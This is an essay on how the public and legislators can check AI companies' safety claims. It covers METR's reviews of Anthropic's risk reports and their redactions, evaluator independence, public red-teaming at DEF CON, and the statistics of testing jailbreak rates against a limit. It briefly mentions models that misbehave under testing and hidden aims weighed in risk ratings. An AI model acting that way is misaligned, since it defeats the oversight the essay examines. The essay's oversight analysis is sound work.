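Anthropic surveyed staff about how they used its model Claude Opus 4.6 and cited the answers as evidence that the risk from automated research was very low. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Almost anybody could understand this mistake, but only someone with access to the individual answers could find it. METR thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate and accepted its conclusion mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. Someone who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic would not have learned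 about the mistake or the inadequate evidence.

### Trusting the interpreters

The August report also covered the danger that AI will speed up AI research faster than people can manage. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version also included the remark that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

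The public sentence matched the company's best estimate but left out a doubt that anyone watching a threshold would want to know about. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR published its own study of the acceleration on the same day. Most of the team thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before late 2025, but they wouldn't have been surprised by a multiple of 1.3 or 3. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Brinsa reports that METR thought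 readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

That is a fair commercial reason, and arguably a safety reason too, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could intensify the race. But it leaves the public with a verdict and very little evidence to check it against. METR did keep the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected its findings, and it included a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. More openness is possible on some subjects. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies made no redactions important to its conclusions beyond those METR noted.

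Cotra, who works at METR, would like evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outsiders would still have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but they wouldn't have to trust its judgement on every hard scientific question. Publication would also expose evaluators who are too friendly to the companies that invite them. She thinks AI companies' current claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify, so she prioritizes producing better evidence over auditing those claims.

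Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its research centre also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

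On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had nearly the same internal access as its own risk assessors, and that the company would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). This should make the verdicts more independent. But evaluators who are free to publish a verdict may still be unable to publish the evidence, as the November study showed, and a company can withdraw voluntary access when the findings become inconvenient.

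Legislators have an advantage over other readers because they can question an interpreter in person. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), METR's president told a Senate subcommittee in September that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had actually done. A senator who can ask what would change a witness's mind is closer to having what O'Neill calls assessable information than a voter who can only read the document. She would be closer still if she could also question a second witness who had seen the same evidence and disagreed.

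### Letting people test the models

Public red-teaming, in which lay people try to make a model misbehave, lets them find some of the facts themselves. At the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas in August 2023, about 2,200 people tested eight language models in 50-minute sessions, producing more than 17,000 conversations. The White House had announced that May that the models' developers would take part.

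One good example can disprove a claim that a model never does something, but showing that failures are rare is much harder. If all 17,000 conversations had been attempts at the same attack on one model, and none had worked, the result would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below about one in 5,700. That would not be enough to establish the rate of one in 10,000 in the example at the start, and it assumes that conference visitors attack as skilfully as a determined criminal.

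People who know a subject well can find mistakes that AI engineers would miss. In January 2024, the AI Democracy Projects brought together election officials and other specialists to put voters' questions to five leading models. Its report, *Seeking Reliable Election Information? Don't Trust AI* (2024), found about half of the answers inaccurate. A county clerk needs no training in machine learning to spot a wrong address for voter registration. In February 2024, participants at an event in Greenwood, a historically Black district of Tulsa, tried to break models and discussed how people there might use them. Participants in such events can report harm and also help decide what counts as harm.

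Public testing is much less useful for catastrophic risks. No government should invite crowds to extract instructions for a nerve agent, and most participants couldn't tell whether the instructions would work. Developers also control which models people may test and what happens to the findings. Uninvited testers risk losing their accounts or being sued. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies promise not to punish good-faith researchers, which would make it easier for outsiders to publish unwelcome results.

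### What a legislator could check

Outsiders can check a company's claim about a safeguard if the company publishes the limit, the method and the pass mark before testing, then reports every attempt. Suppose the limit is one success in 10,000 attempts to get dangerous help, and testers succeed three times in 30,000 representative attempts. The observed rate equals the limit, but the true rate could be as high as about one in 3,900 at 95% confidence, so the test hasn't shown that the model meets the limit. Zero successes in 30,000 would have shown it at the same confidence level. A legislator's assistant with a statistics textbook could work this out without seeing any dangerous answers, though she would need a specialist to judge whether the attempts resembled real attacks.

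Incident records are also easy to check if they give the dates when an incident happened, when the company found it and when it reported it. Anyone could then see, for example, that a January break-in became known only in August. Readers can check a framework's definite promises by comparing versions to see whether the company has removed any.

Nobody can check a rating of "low" catastrophic risk by counting failures, because the rating depends on judgements about capabilities, hidden aims and monitoring. A long report supporting the rating is mostly useful to other specialists, who can dispute its reasoning. With an audit opinion or an evaluator's summary, the public has to trust the auditor or evaluator instead of the company. That can be a real improvement if the auditor or evaluator is independent and has seen the evidence. Disclosure would be more useful if companies also had to state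 what the rating depends on and what finding would overturn it. If the rating is low mainly because capability is limited, a legislator could ask for a new assessment whenever capability passes a stated level. Where evidence has to stay secret, legislative staff with security clearance could read the full version and tell the public whether the redactions make the risk look smaller.

None of these disclosures would give a citizen the power to stop a model. If a company published a test result that clearly exceeded the legislature's one-in-10,000 limit, California could fine it under SB 53 for lying about the result or breaking its own framework, but not for releasing the model. The citizen can't read the White House framework for reviewing models, so that doesn't help her either.
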